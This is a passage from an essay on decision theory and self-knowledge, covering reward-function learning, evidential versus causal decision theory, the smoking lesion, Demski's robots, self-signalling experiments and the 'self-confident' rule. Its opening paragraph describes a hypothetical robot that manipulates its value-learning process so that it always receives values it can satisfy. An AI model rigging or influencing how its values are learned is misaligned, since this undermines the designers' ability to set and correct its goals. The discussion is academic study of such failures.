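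Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg set out two conditions on such learning in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which values it ends up with. The trick violates this condition because it raises the average credence in "deaths" from one half to 1. But an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose the robot's oven works on half of all days, and the robot can arrange to receive the answer "cakes" when the oven works and "deaths" when it doesn't. Each answer is still equally likely, but the robot always receives values it can satisfy that day.

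The stronger condition, *uninfluenceable* learning, rules this out too. It requires the agent's credence in each candidate $i$, after a history $h$ of what it has done and observed, to have the form

$$p_i(h) = \sum_{\mu} P(i \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the environment might be. The environment determines how probable each candidate is, and the agent's acts can affect only how much it finds out about the environment. For instance, the robot's values could depend on what its programmers wanted before it was switched on. It could investigate that fact or ignore it, but tricking the programmers later would not change it.

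Nora meets this condition only if there is already a fact about which candidate is hers. In that case, the weekend at sea is evidence, and she has no reason to choose her companions to get a particular answer. If her values are unsettled, spending every weekend with keen sailors may make her prefer sailing without showing that she preferred it all along.

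## What if a choice reveals what the agent wants?

Nora could learn about her tastes from a weekend at sea, but also from her own decisions. If she books a boat for the whole summer, that is some evidence that candidate 1 is her utility function. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives this evidence no weight when she compares her options, because booking a boat doesn't change what she already wanted. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does give it weight, so an EDT agent may avoid something she would enjoy because of what choosing it would reveal about her.

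### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an imaginary case in which some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them enjoy smoking. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than nonsmokers, even though smoking does not cause it. *Smoking Lesion*, an article on the Alignment Forum, calls this setup needlessly confusing because smoking does cause cancer in reality.

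Suppose a woman gains 10 units of utility from smoking and would lose 100 from getting cancer. She knows that 80% of smokers get cancer and 20% of non-smokers do. By the EDT formula, the expected utility of smoking is 10 − 80 = −70 and that of not smoking is −20, so she should not smoke. The CDT formula uses the same chance of cancer, $c$, whether or not she smokes. The expected utility of smoking is then 10 − 100$c$ and that of not smoking is −100$c$, so she should smoke.

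Most people side with CDT here. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news", like an ostrich that hides its head to avoid seeing bad things. Isaacs and Levinstein question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024). They argue that an agent who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act needs to consider only the worlds in which she performs it, and the conditional probability measures how likely cancer is in those worlds. They admit that this can also seem strange in some moods, because smoking can't affect a lesion that is already there.

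### Noticing the desire

Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1982 by arguing that it doesn't forbid smoking after all. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and the woman can notice whether she wants to. Philosophers call the feeling a "tickle" and the argument the *tickle defence*. Once she has noticed her craving, she already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it:

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{craving, smoking}) = P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{craving, not smoking})$$

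If 80% of people with the craving get cancer, smoking is now worth 10 − 80 = −70 and not smoking −80, so EDT recommends smoking too. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) describes this as conditioning on a *confounder*, a variable that accounts for a misleading correlation. Conditioning on the lesion would also work, but she can't observe it. Conditioning on the craving is enough because the craving lies on the causal path from the lesion to smoking.

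The defence therefore depends on self-knowledge, though it need not be perfect. Smoking adds 10 to the woman's utility and cancer subtracts 100, so EDT advises against smoking only if the act would raise her probability of cancer by more than 0.1. If she already knows fairly well how strong her craving is, smoking may raise it by less than that. But if the lesion also affects her choice in ways she doesn't notice, as the position of the stockings affected Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, then smoking is still evidence about her health even after she has examined her feelings carefully.

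The problem's statistics may also be impossible. They require people with the lesion to smoke more often than people without it, but if everyone follows EDT and abstains, nobody smokes and the correlation doesn't exist. The statistics would have to come from people who decide in some other way, and an EDT agent would then need a reason to think the statistics apply to her. So the smoking lesion is not a clear counterexample to EDT.

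### Robots that don't know what they like

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski tried to repair the problem by describing robots that have no beliefs about what their utility functions are. Each robot has an *epistemic module*, which holds its beliefs about the world, and a *decision module*, which combines these beliefs with the utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module can't observe this calculation, so the robot never notices a craving, and the tickle defence does not apply.

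Half the robots are smoke-lovers, and the other half get nothing from smoking except a small expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. All the robots know this, but none has seen the list. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Smokes and dies | Smokes and lives | Abstains and dies | Abstains and lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
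| Non-smoke-lover | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

EDT needs the probability of dying given that the robot smokes, which is undefined if no robot ever smokes. Demski therefore assumes that each robot smokes at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Robots that aren't smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke more often than this.

Smoke-lovers can't settle on the same rate. If they did, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and every smoke-lover would decide to smoke for the extra 10. But if they all smoked, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would all stop. They are indifferent only when smoking raises the probability of death by exactly 0.1. Suppose smoke-lovers smoke $k$ times as often as non-smoke-lovers. Since the two groups are the same size,

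$$P(\text{dies} \mid \text{smokes}) = \frac{k\varepsilon}{k\varepsilon + \varepsilon} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

Almost all robots abstain, so the probability of death for a robot that abstains stays at about 0.5. The probability for one that smokes, $k/(k+1)$, is 0.1 higher when it equals 0.6, which makes $k$ = 1.5. Smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover, the same as abstaining. Smoke-lovers therefore hardly ever smoke, doing so with probability 1.5$\varepsilon$. A smoke-lover that follows CDT takes its probability of death to be 0.5 whatever it does, so it values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, and it smokes.

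A commenter on the post worked out what happens with other proportions and checked the results with a simulation. If smoke-lovers make up a share $n$ of the robots, and $n$ is below 0.9, they smoke with probability

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{1}{9n - 10n^2}\right)$$

When $n$ is above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke much more, with probability 10 − 9/$n$, because abstaining is too weak a sign of safety to be worth giving up 10 utility. For example, when 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, they smoke about 53% of the time.

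Both the intuition that smoke-lovers should smoke and the payoffs count against EDT here. The hunter's list is fixed, so every smoke-lover dies, and those that follow CDT end up with −90 while nearly all those that follow EDT end up with −100. Defenders of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem often point out that one-boxers get richer, but the same kind of argument favours CDT here.

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but thinks the design realistically extrapolates from the AI systems of the time and is not a particularly bad model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. Later experiments by Atkinson and colleagues give some support to the comparison with AI systems. Early in training, their largest model chose according to its new preferences but could barely report them.

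### How much ignorance does the example need?

The idea behind the robots is that CDT and EDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its own decision. A real agent often can't, so its act may carry information about the inputs it missed. CDT corrects for this by ignoring any connection between the act and the rest of the world that would disappear if the agent knew all those inputs.

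Another commenter tried to produce the same effect without hiding anything from the agent. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It thinks the chance of success is 50%, but by giving up 10 it can do a calculation that will change this estimate to either 1% or 99%. Doing the calculation first is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, and attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent could not settle on always calculating first. If it always did, it would take an attempt as a sign that it had calculated a 99% chance of success, so attempting the mission without the calculation would seem to be worth 89. The commenter expected it to do the calculation most of the time but sometimes to attempt the mission without it.

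This example fails because an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation yet, so an attempt would be no evidence of a good result. The commenter later accepted that the example had confused acting with computing, but still thought it useful for showing how badly designed an agent must be before CDT and EDT differ. The robots are different because the missing information is the utility function itself, which they use to choose but can't include in their beliefs.

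Choosing a policy in advance doesn't obviously help the robots either. In some problems, an EDT agent does better if it commits to a policy before learning certain facts. A robot has never learned its utility function, so there is no earlier time when it knew less about it. One suggestion in the discussion was that every robot could adopt the policy "follow CDT, using whatever my true utility function is". Demski replied that a non-smoke-lover would object to this policy. As far as it knows, its true utility function could be a smoke-lover's, so the policy could make it smoke, which it values at −1. It would prefer to write a dislike of smoking into the policy, but doing so would reveal which type of robot it was.

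### When the evidence helps

Another reply reverses the example. In this version, the robots don't care whether they live or die. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of utility, but then makes it terribly ill, which takes away 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots.

| | Smokes and dies | Smokes and lives | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
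| Smoke-lover | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | −100 | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list. Smoking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so the robot abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and will die before it gets ill, so smoking is worth about 10. The EDT robot is right, and the CDT robot loses 10 by abstaining.

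EDT does not guarantee this gain if robots also smoke at random. Smoking is worth more than 0 to a smoke-lover only if at least 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers must already smoke about nine times as often as the others. If both types smoke only at random, half the smokers are smoke-lovers, and an EDT robot also values smoking at −40. Smoke-lovers could therefore settle into smoking regularly, which earns them the 10, or into smoking only at random, which does not.

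A defender of CDT answered with the same payoffs in a different story. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows which kind they are. A magic sword will guide a good person to heroic deeds, which she values at 10, but will make an evil person itch for the rest of her life, which she values at -100. A good person who knows only that half the population is evil should surely leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. In real life, she might feel a warm glow at the thought of heroic deeds and conclude that she was good, but the example rules out learning about oneself by introspection.

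This is a good defence of CDT as a guide for someone who has only those beliefs, but it doesn't show that the sword would have harmed her. She would take the sword if she followed a rule that conditioned on her actual utility function. In the original example, a smoke-lover doesn't need such a rule, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not the smoke-lover is on the hunter's list. In the reversed example, the best act depends on whether it is on the list, so not knowing its own utility function can leave it worse off even if it reasons causally.

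### Scoring every outcome with one utility function

The commenter who proposed the reversed table blames a mismatch in the robots' calculation, where the utilities contain information about the robot that its probabilities leave out. A smoke-lover gives some probability to being a non-smoke-lover, but scores that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. In the reversed table, for example, a smoke-lover that abstains avoids an outcome it values at −90, although an actual non-smoke-lover would value that outcome at −100.

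The calculation becomes consistent if the robot scores each possibility with the utility function it would have in that case. Write $S_1$ for being a smoke-lover and $S_2$ for being a non-smoke-lover, with utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$:

$$V(A) = P(S_1 \mid A)\,E[U_1 \mid S_1, A] + P(S_2 \mid A)\,E[U_2 \mid S_2, A]$$

This is again the credence-weighted sum over candidate utility functions, except that the credences may depend on the act. They don't in this case, because both types of robot do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice is no evidence of a robot's type. In the original example, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so every robot smokes under both EDT and CDT.

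The drawback is that no robot acts on its own utility function any more. Non-smoke-lovers now smoke, even though it lowers their utility by 1. In the reversed example, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so smoke-lovers abstain and miss out on 10. The robots also need a common utility scale. If we multiply all of a non-smoke-lover's utilities by 20, smoking lowers its utility by 20, and lowers utility by 5 on average across the robots. All the robots then abstain in the original example, though nobody's preferences have changed. These robots have access to their utility functions when they choose, so ignoring those functions seems wasteful. An agent with no such access would have to choose in some way like this.

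Demski suggested a rule that keeps the agent's own utilities. For each act, the robot updates its beliefs assuming it performs that act. It then holds those beliefs fixed and calculates how much better the act is than the alternative. In the original example, this *gain* is +10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, whatever the robot believes about its type, so a smoke-lover smokes.

The rule fails in the reversed example. If smoke-lovers usually smoke, the gain from smoking is 10. If $p$ is the probability that a robot that abstains is a smoke-lover, the gain from abstaining is

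$$p(0 - 10) + (1-p)(0 + 90) = 90 - 100p$$

This is more than 10 whenever $p$ is below 0.8. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, and smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others, so $p$ is at most 0.5 and the robot abstains. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) proposes a rule for such cases that doesn't require a single best act. Under his rule, an act is permissible if CDT would still allow it after the agent had updated on choosing it. He considers someone choosing between two ice creams, A and B, when a trait she can't observe determines which she would find tastier. Choosing either one suggests that she has the trait that makes it taste better, so she will be glad of whichever she chooses.

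In the original example, Pruss's rule requires a smoke-lover to smoke, because smoking is still better by 10 whichever act it chooses. In the reversed example, the rule permits both acts, provided that smoke-lovers usually smoke. A robot that smokes can be confident that it is a smoke-lover and was right to smoke, while one that abstains will think it would probably have become ill if it had smoked. That seems a fair description of a robot with no other way to find out what it is, but the rule doesn't help the robot get the 10. Pruss admits that his rule sometimes permits no act.

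### Acting to get good news about oneself

Economists have used a similar division of the mind to explain how people behave. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) describes a person who is unsure of some disposition of her own, such as how generous she is, and treats this as uncertainty about her true utility function. Her "gut" knows the disposition and uses it when she chooses, but her conscious mind can only infer it from what she does, much as the robots' epistemic modules must.

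Let $\theta$ be the disposition, $u(x,\theta)$ the ordinary utility of choosing $x$, and $V(\theta)$ how pleased she would be to find out that her disposition was $\theta$. Her beliefs about herself are $f(\theta)$ before the choice and $f(\theta \mid x)$ after it. She chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(x,\theta) + \lambda \sum_{\theta} V(\theta)\,\bigl(f(\theta \mid x) - f(\theta)\bigr)$$

The second term is *diagnostic utility*, the pleasure or pain of what the choice reveals, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives it. A small act can have a large diagnostic utility. As Prelec and Bodner point out, someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had taken the whole plate.

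In the simplest version of Prelec and Bodner's model, people interpret their own acts correctly. Someone who gives 25 cents to charity can't take this as proof that she is generous if even a selfish person would give 25 cents to feel generous. She has to give her good deeds less credit because she may have done them to look good to herself, just as she would give less credit to someone else's. Prelec and Bodner doubt that people always reason this way.

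One of their examples concerns Tom, who faces a temptation and dislikes the thought of being someone who enjoys such things. The strength of the temptation is the sum of his lasting inclination and the attraction of this particular occasion, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose giving in has other disadvantages worth 0.5. If Tom didn't care about his self-image, he would give in whenever the temptation was above 0.5, which is 87.5% of the time. Now suppose his diagnostic utility falls by one unit for each unit of inclination he discovers, and $\lambda$ = 1. The threshold then rises to about 0.84, and he gives in about 65% of the time. At this threshold, he expects his inclination to be 0.62 if he gives in and 0.28 if he abstains, and the difference of 0.34 equals the rise in the threshold.

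Tom doesn't end up with a better opinion of himself on average. Before he chooses, he expects his inclination to be 0.5. Abstaining improves his opinion of himself and giving in worsens it, but over many such occasions the two effects cancel out, because correct updating can't raise an average. He has turned down temptations between 0.5 and 0.84 that would have given him more enjoyment than harm, with no lasting improvement in his self-image. This resembles the smoke-lovers' loss of 10. He benefits overall only if abstaining has benefits not included in these numbers, for instance because he tends to neglect the future when he is tempted.

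But self-signalling doesn't show that people follow EDT. If good news about oneself is pleasant, the act causes that pleasure, so a causal decision theorist can count it. She should not count the good disposition itself, because the act didn't produce it. In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) contrast their approach with models, such as those of the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, that treat a person as a series of selves over time. Self-signalling in these models is entirely causal, because an earlier self can influence what a later one believes, for example when the later self remembers the act but not the motive.

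### The cold-water experiment

The best-known evidence that people act this way comes from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they were in a study of the psychological and medical aspects of athletics.

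Between the two tests, the researchers told the students that people with a certain inborn heart condition live shorter lives, and that the effect of exercise on a person's tolerance of cold could reveal whether she had it. They told half the students that people with the condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and the other half that they tolerate it worse. Nothing the students did in the water could change their hearts. Yet most of them changed how long they held out in the direction they believed indicated a healthy heart, and Prelec and Bodner report that most were not aware of trying to. Tiredness or practice can't explain this, because either would have affected both groups in the same way.

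Only students who didn't notice that they were holding out on purpose could take their times as good news about their hearts. A student who did notice would have known that her time was weak evidence. Her awareness of the effort would play the same role as the craving in the tickle defence, since it would explain the act and remove its value as evidence.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how anyone can try to do something without noticing. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that wanting a healthy heart led the students both to shift their tolerance and to believe they weren't doing so, without any intention to deceive themselves. In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), he rejects the idea that self-deception works like one person deceiving another. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a biased interpretation of the evidence is not enough to explain the result, because the students manufactured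 the evidence. To shift their tolerance in the right direction, something in them had to register both how long they would naturally have held out and how long they actually did. On either account, the students were wrong about why they acted, so the experiment is evidence that they didn't know their own decision procedure.

Later experiments also suggest that the effect depends on people not seeing their own motives clearly. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their reports of their effort indicated the opposite. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) describes four experiments in which people tracked a dot. Participants shifted their performance to get a favourable diagnosis only when the feedback was vague enough for them to treat their deliberate actions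 as something they had merely observed.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe an unpublished study in which Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch compared what shoppers would pay for foods such as apples and cookies. Shoppers would pay relatively more for a healthy food when the alternatives included unhealthy ones, which made choosing it a sign of self-control. They would also pay relatively more for an indulgent food when all the options were indulgent, since choosing it was then no sign of weakness. This fits the model, though a shopper could also enjoy an apple more because she had turned down a cookie to get it.

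Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offered people money for their performance on a categorisation task and repeatedly asked them how well they were doing. Their answers could not improve their results, but the size of the reward affected how much they deceived themselves. People who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident, and the researchers presume they didn't know they were doing it.

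## Should a decision rule use facts about the agent that the agent does not know?

Demski's smoke-loving robots use their utility functions every time they choose but have no beliefs about what those functions are. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that a decision rule should use such facts about the agent. They propose evaluating acts by the agent's credences conditional on her decision situation, meaning her actual credences, utilities and available acts, whether or not she knows what these are.

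### A bet that cannot win

In their main example, Jane has a credence of one half that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if it stays dry and loses $1 if it rains. Its expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she takes it. If it rains, she was just unlucky, because someone with the same beliefs and desires could have won.

Jane is also unsure of her own credence in rain. She has a credence of one half that it is one half. A second bet wins $2 if her credence in rain is not one half, and loses $1 if it is. By the standard formula this bet is worth 50 cents too, so she should take it. But this time she could not have won, because anyone with Jane's beliefs has a credence of one half in rain.

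Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational agent would never make such a choice. Their principle of *Anti-Futility* forbids choosing A over B if, holding the agent's decision situation fixed, A must turn out worse than B. The familiar dominance principle is weaker, because it rules out an act only if another act does better in every state the agent considers possible. It doesn't rule out Jane's choice, since she considers it possible that her credence isn't one half.

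A defender of the standard rule could reply that Jane cannot tell that the bet is futile. She is in the same position as someone who bets against a mathematical theorem she hasn't had time to check, and we wouldn't usually call that person irrational. Anti-Futility is appealing, but the case for giving up the standard rule also depends on whether a workable alternative does better.

### The self-confident rule

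Let $\omega$ be the actual world, and let $c_\omega$, $u_\omega$ and $A_\omega$ be the agent's credences, utility function and available acts in that world. Together they make up her decision situation, $d(\omega)$. If her acts are independent of the state of the world, the standard rule is to choose the act $a$ from $A_\omega$ that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_{\omega'} c_\omega(\omega')\,u_\omega(a,\omega')$$

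The *self-confident* rule replaces her credences with conditional ones:

$$EU^{*}(a) = \sum_{\omega'} c_\omega\bigl(\omega' \mid D = d(\omega)\bigr)\,u_\omega(a,\omega')$$

Here $D = d(\omega)$ is the proposition that her decision situation is the one she is actually in. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) each have a self-confident version, which uses these conditional credences in the theory's usual formula.

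Conditional on Jane's actual situation, her credence in rain is certain to be one half, so the second bet is worth −$1 and she declines it. The first bet is still worth 50 cents, since her state of mind has no bearing on the weather. She can choose this way without knowing her conditional credences, as long as they determine what she does.

It is easiest to imagine a machine following a rule that depends on facts it does not know about itself. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that a self-confident rule would give Hal, their robot servant, the practical benefits of self-knowledge even if Hal lacked that knowledge.

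Their rule is easy to apply to the smoking robots, which they don't discuss. Conditional on being a smoke-lover, a robot is certain to be on the hunter's list. In the original example it therefore compares −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining, and in the reversed example it compares 10 with 0, so it smokes in both. A robot that isn't a smoke-lover compares −1 with 0 in the original example and −100 with 0 in the reversed one, so it abstains in both.

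Every robot thus does what is best for it under both EDT and CDT, whatever the other robots do. With the standard rules, by contrast, smoke-lovers that followed EDT hardly ever smoked in the original example, and those that followed CDT missed out on 10 in the reversed one. To implement this design, a robot's epistemic module could store one set of beliefs for each type of robot, and its decision module could use the set that matches the robot's utility function.

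The rule requires the agent to give her actual decision situation a credence above zero, because otherwise the conditional credences are undefined. It therefore doesn't apply to the smoker in Heidhues and colleagues' model, who never doubts that he maximises a particular utility function, though it isn't actually his. The standard rule still applies to him.

### Reasoning by cases

Isaacs and Levinstein give versions of two well-known problems in which a rule that depends on more information hidden from the agent is easier to follow than one that depends on less.

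The first comes from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. CDT recommends pressing the button if he thinks he probably isn't a psychopath.

In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Paul doesn't know whether he really prefers the psychopaths dead. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that he does, that 80% of people with this preference are psychopaths, and that nobody else is. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 8%. If he does have the preference, and killing the others is worth 10 to him while dying is worth −100, pressing has a value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 under the standard causal formula. So he should press, but he can't work this out because he doesn't know his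 utilities.

Under self-confident CDT, he can reason by cases:

- If he prefers the psychopaths dead, then conditional on that preference he is 80% likely to be one. Pressing is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78.
- If he would rather let them live, he has no reason to press.

He shouldn't press in either case, so he can follow the rule without finding out what he wants. This result depends on his evidence about himself coming from his utilities. If he already knew he had the preference and still thought he was unlikely to be a psychopath, conditioning on it would change nothing, and self-confident CDT would also recommend pressing. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the details of the problem can be filled in many ways, none of which has an agreed answer.

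The other problem is a variant of the smoking lesion. Someone offers Susan a Camel cigarette. She knows that she would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but not whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is also sure that people who prefer one of these brands are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer, but she can't tell which brand she associates with it. In fact, she prefers Camels and associates them with the condition. Under standard EDT, she should refuse the cigarette because accepting it would be bad news about her health. She can't work that out because she doesn't know her own credences.

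Self-confident EDT first conditions on the agent's actual preferences and credences. Given those, her preference for Camels has probability 1, so smoking one is no further evidence about that preference or her health. The same would be true if she preferred Marlboros, so she can conclude that she should smoke.

This version of the tickle defence does not require the smoker to notice her craving, whereas Eells's version did. Once her preference is taken into account, smoking is no longer bad news, even if she is unaware of that preference. The approach works only for influences that belong to the decision situation, namely her credences, utilities and acts. If the condition made people reach for whatever was nearest, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the right-most stockings, that habit would be part of her decision procedure instead. Smoking could then still be bad news unless she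 also conditioned on the procedure.

### Losing 25 cents in every world

The standard rule can also make an agent lose money whatever the world is like. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and in both cases she thinks her credence is equally likely to be high or low. There are then four possible worlds, and her credences in them are as follows.

| | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
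|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credences if high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Her credences if low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone offers her two bets at 25 cents each. Bet 1 pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and bet 2 pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. If her credence is high, she thinks bet 1 has a 30% chance of winning and bet 2 a 20% chance, so she buys only bet 1, which pays only if her credence is low. If her credence is low, the percentages are reversed, so she buys only bet 2, which pays only if her credence is high. She therefore loses 25 cents in all four worlds.

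A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that is certain to lose. In an ordinary Dutch book, the agent buys the same bets in every world, and nobody with coherent credences would agree to one. Jane's credences are coherent, and she is offered the same bets in every world, but which ones she buys depends on a fact about herself that she doesn't know. Her bets therefore form a *fixed-option* Dutch book. A self-confident Jane would buy bet 2 when her credence is high and bet 1 when it is low. In each case the bet has a conditional probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of winning, so she expects to gain 15 cents.

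Jane is vulnerable because she doesn't trust her own credences. If hers is low, and she supposes that it is at least 0.6, she still thinks rain is only 40% likely. More generally, an agent trusts herself if, for every quantity $X$ and number $x$,

$$E\bigl(X \mid E(X) \ge x\bigr) \ge x$$

If an agent supposes that her own estimate of something is at least $x$, her estimate on that supposition must also be at least $x$. Anyone who violates this condition and maximises expected utility in the standard way is vulnerable to a fixed-option Dutch book.

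One could fault Jane's beliefs rather than her decision rule. Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that people should sometimes be unsure what their evidence supports but should always be disposed to treat it as a guide. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even someone who is badly wrong about her own beliefs can avoid a sure loss if she follows a suitable principle linking those beliefs to her beliefs about them. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that an agent's credences may be as opaque to her as a stranger's, in which case she may reasonably be suspicious of them.

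But even an agent who trusts herself can violate Anti-Futility. Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe this kind of agent in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*. Ruth tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she becomes certain that it did, and if it lands tails, her credence in each side stays at one half. After tails, she can't infer the result from her own doubt, because she doesn't know that she is in doubt. She thinks she is just as likely to be certain of heads.

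No fixed set of offers can guarantee that Ruth loses. But after seeing tails, she would accept a bet that wins $2 if she is certain of heads and loses $1 if she isn't, even though she can't win it. A self-confident Ruth would decline that bet. She would also bet any amount on tails, because only someone who has seen tails has a credence of one half, yet she would still say that heads and tails were equally likely.

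### Would the agent want to follow the rule?

Isaacs and Levinstein use Good's theorem to argue that a standard agent should expect to do better by being self-confident. The theorem is usually applied to learning, but mathematically it only compares two sets of credences. It implies that an agent expects to choose at least as well with her credences conditional on the truth about some question as with her present credences. The question can be what her decision situation is, and the result doesn't require her to learn the answer.

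This argument has a limit, which they acknowledge in a footnote. The theorem applies to the particular credences the agent has now, but not in general to "my credences, whatever they are". Suppose Jane's credence in rain is high, at 0.6, and she considers a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't. She expects to gain 20 cents from the bet (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). But she thinks there is an even chance that her credence is low, and a self-confident Jane with a low credence would turn the bet down. A plan to be self-confident with whatever credences she has is therefore worth only 10 cents to her. She would rather commit to taking the bet, because she doesn't trust the credences she might have.

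The argument can also fail when acts and states aren't independent, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast only on the agent's credences and utilities. Conditional on these, taking one box is no evidence about the forecast, so self-confident EDT recommends taking both. A standard EDT agent who is unsure enough about her own credences and utilities takes one box and expects to be much richer for it, so she doesn't want to follow self-confident EDT.

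Isaacs and Levinstein answer that if EDT or CDT favours the unconditional credences, that counts against the theory. By any standard measure of accuracy, an agent must expect her credences conditional on a truth to be at least as accurate as her present ones, and they think more accurate credences can't be a worse basis for action. A one-boxer would deny this last claim, because she already accepts that people who know what is in the opaque box, and so take both boxes, tend to end up poorer. For agents whose acts and states are independent, the argument from Good's theorem is strong, but it won't convince anyone who rejects CDT because of Newcomb's problem.

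### Guidance from the inside

The most obvious objection is that no one could follow the self-confident rule deliberately. The philosopher Frank Jackson, whom Isaacs and Levinstein quote, held that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind". A self-confident agent would stake her life to win a nickel on a proposition that correctly specifies her exact decision situation. She might well think the proposition false, expect to die, and have no idea why she was accepting the bet.

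Isaacs and Levinstein accept this consequence, but reply that standard decision theory can't always guide an agent from her own perspective either, because it too depends on credences and utilities that she may not know. They say that any agent who is unsure of her decision situation is something of a sleepwalker, so she may as well be one who wins her bets. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, similarly concludes that if we have no privileged access to our own minds, no norm can guide us in every case.

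But a norm that sometimes fails to guide people can still be much more useful than one that can't guide them. Someone who follows the standard rule with slightly wrong estimates of her utilities usually loses only a little. If she instead tries to follow the self-confident rule, is 99.9% sure which decision situation she is in, and treats that best guess as certain, she will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying to gain a nickel. The rule depends on her actual situation, which she might misidentify. It therefore seems a good specification for a machine that applies it automatically, but a dangerous instruction to give a person, except where she can reason by cases as Paul and Susan do.

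In *Perspectives and good dispositions*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2024) discusses the related worry that people can follow some norms, such as "Choose the best!", only by luck. A common diagnosis, which she disputes, is that such norms refer to facts outside the agent's perspective. Self-confidence complicates this diagnosis. An agent's credences and utilities belong to her perspective in that they are her own beliefs and desires, but she may be no better able to report them than facts about the outside world.

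Constructivists, who think that credences only summarise an agent's preferences, raise a different objection. They would normally say that someone who will bet on a proposition at any odds is certain of it, so on their view no agent can doubt a fact about herself and still bet on it at any odds. In reply, Isaacs and Levinstein extend a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that describes an agent by two rankings, one of how likely she thinks things are and one of what she prefers. Her likelihood ranking can leave several decision situations open even when her preference ranking treats all but the actual one as impossible. This reply works for anyone who accepts that confidence is more than a willingness to bet, but Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a strict constructivist may not accept that.

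### Which hidden facts may a rule use?

If a decision rule may use utilities the agent doesn't know, it might seem that the rule could use any other fact the agent doesn't know. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and floodwater is rising. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft and doesn't know which one the miners are in. "Act as if you knew where the miners are" would be an excellent rule, but the rescuer can't follow it. Isaacs and Levinstein consider similar rules, under which agents act as if they were sure of their own height or of everything that is true.

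They reply that credences, utilities and available acts are already inputs to every decision theory, whereas height and the location of miners are not. They don't object to the other rules in principle. If engineers could build an agent whose acts depended on its height, it might be a good idea to make it height-confident. On this view, what matters is which facts can control the choice. A choice can depend on a stored utility function even if the agent has no beliefs about that function, but it can depend on the miners' location only if something carries that information to the rescuer.

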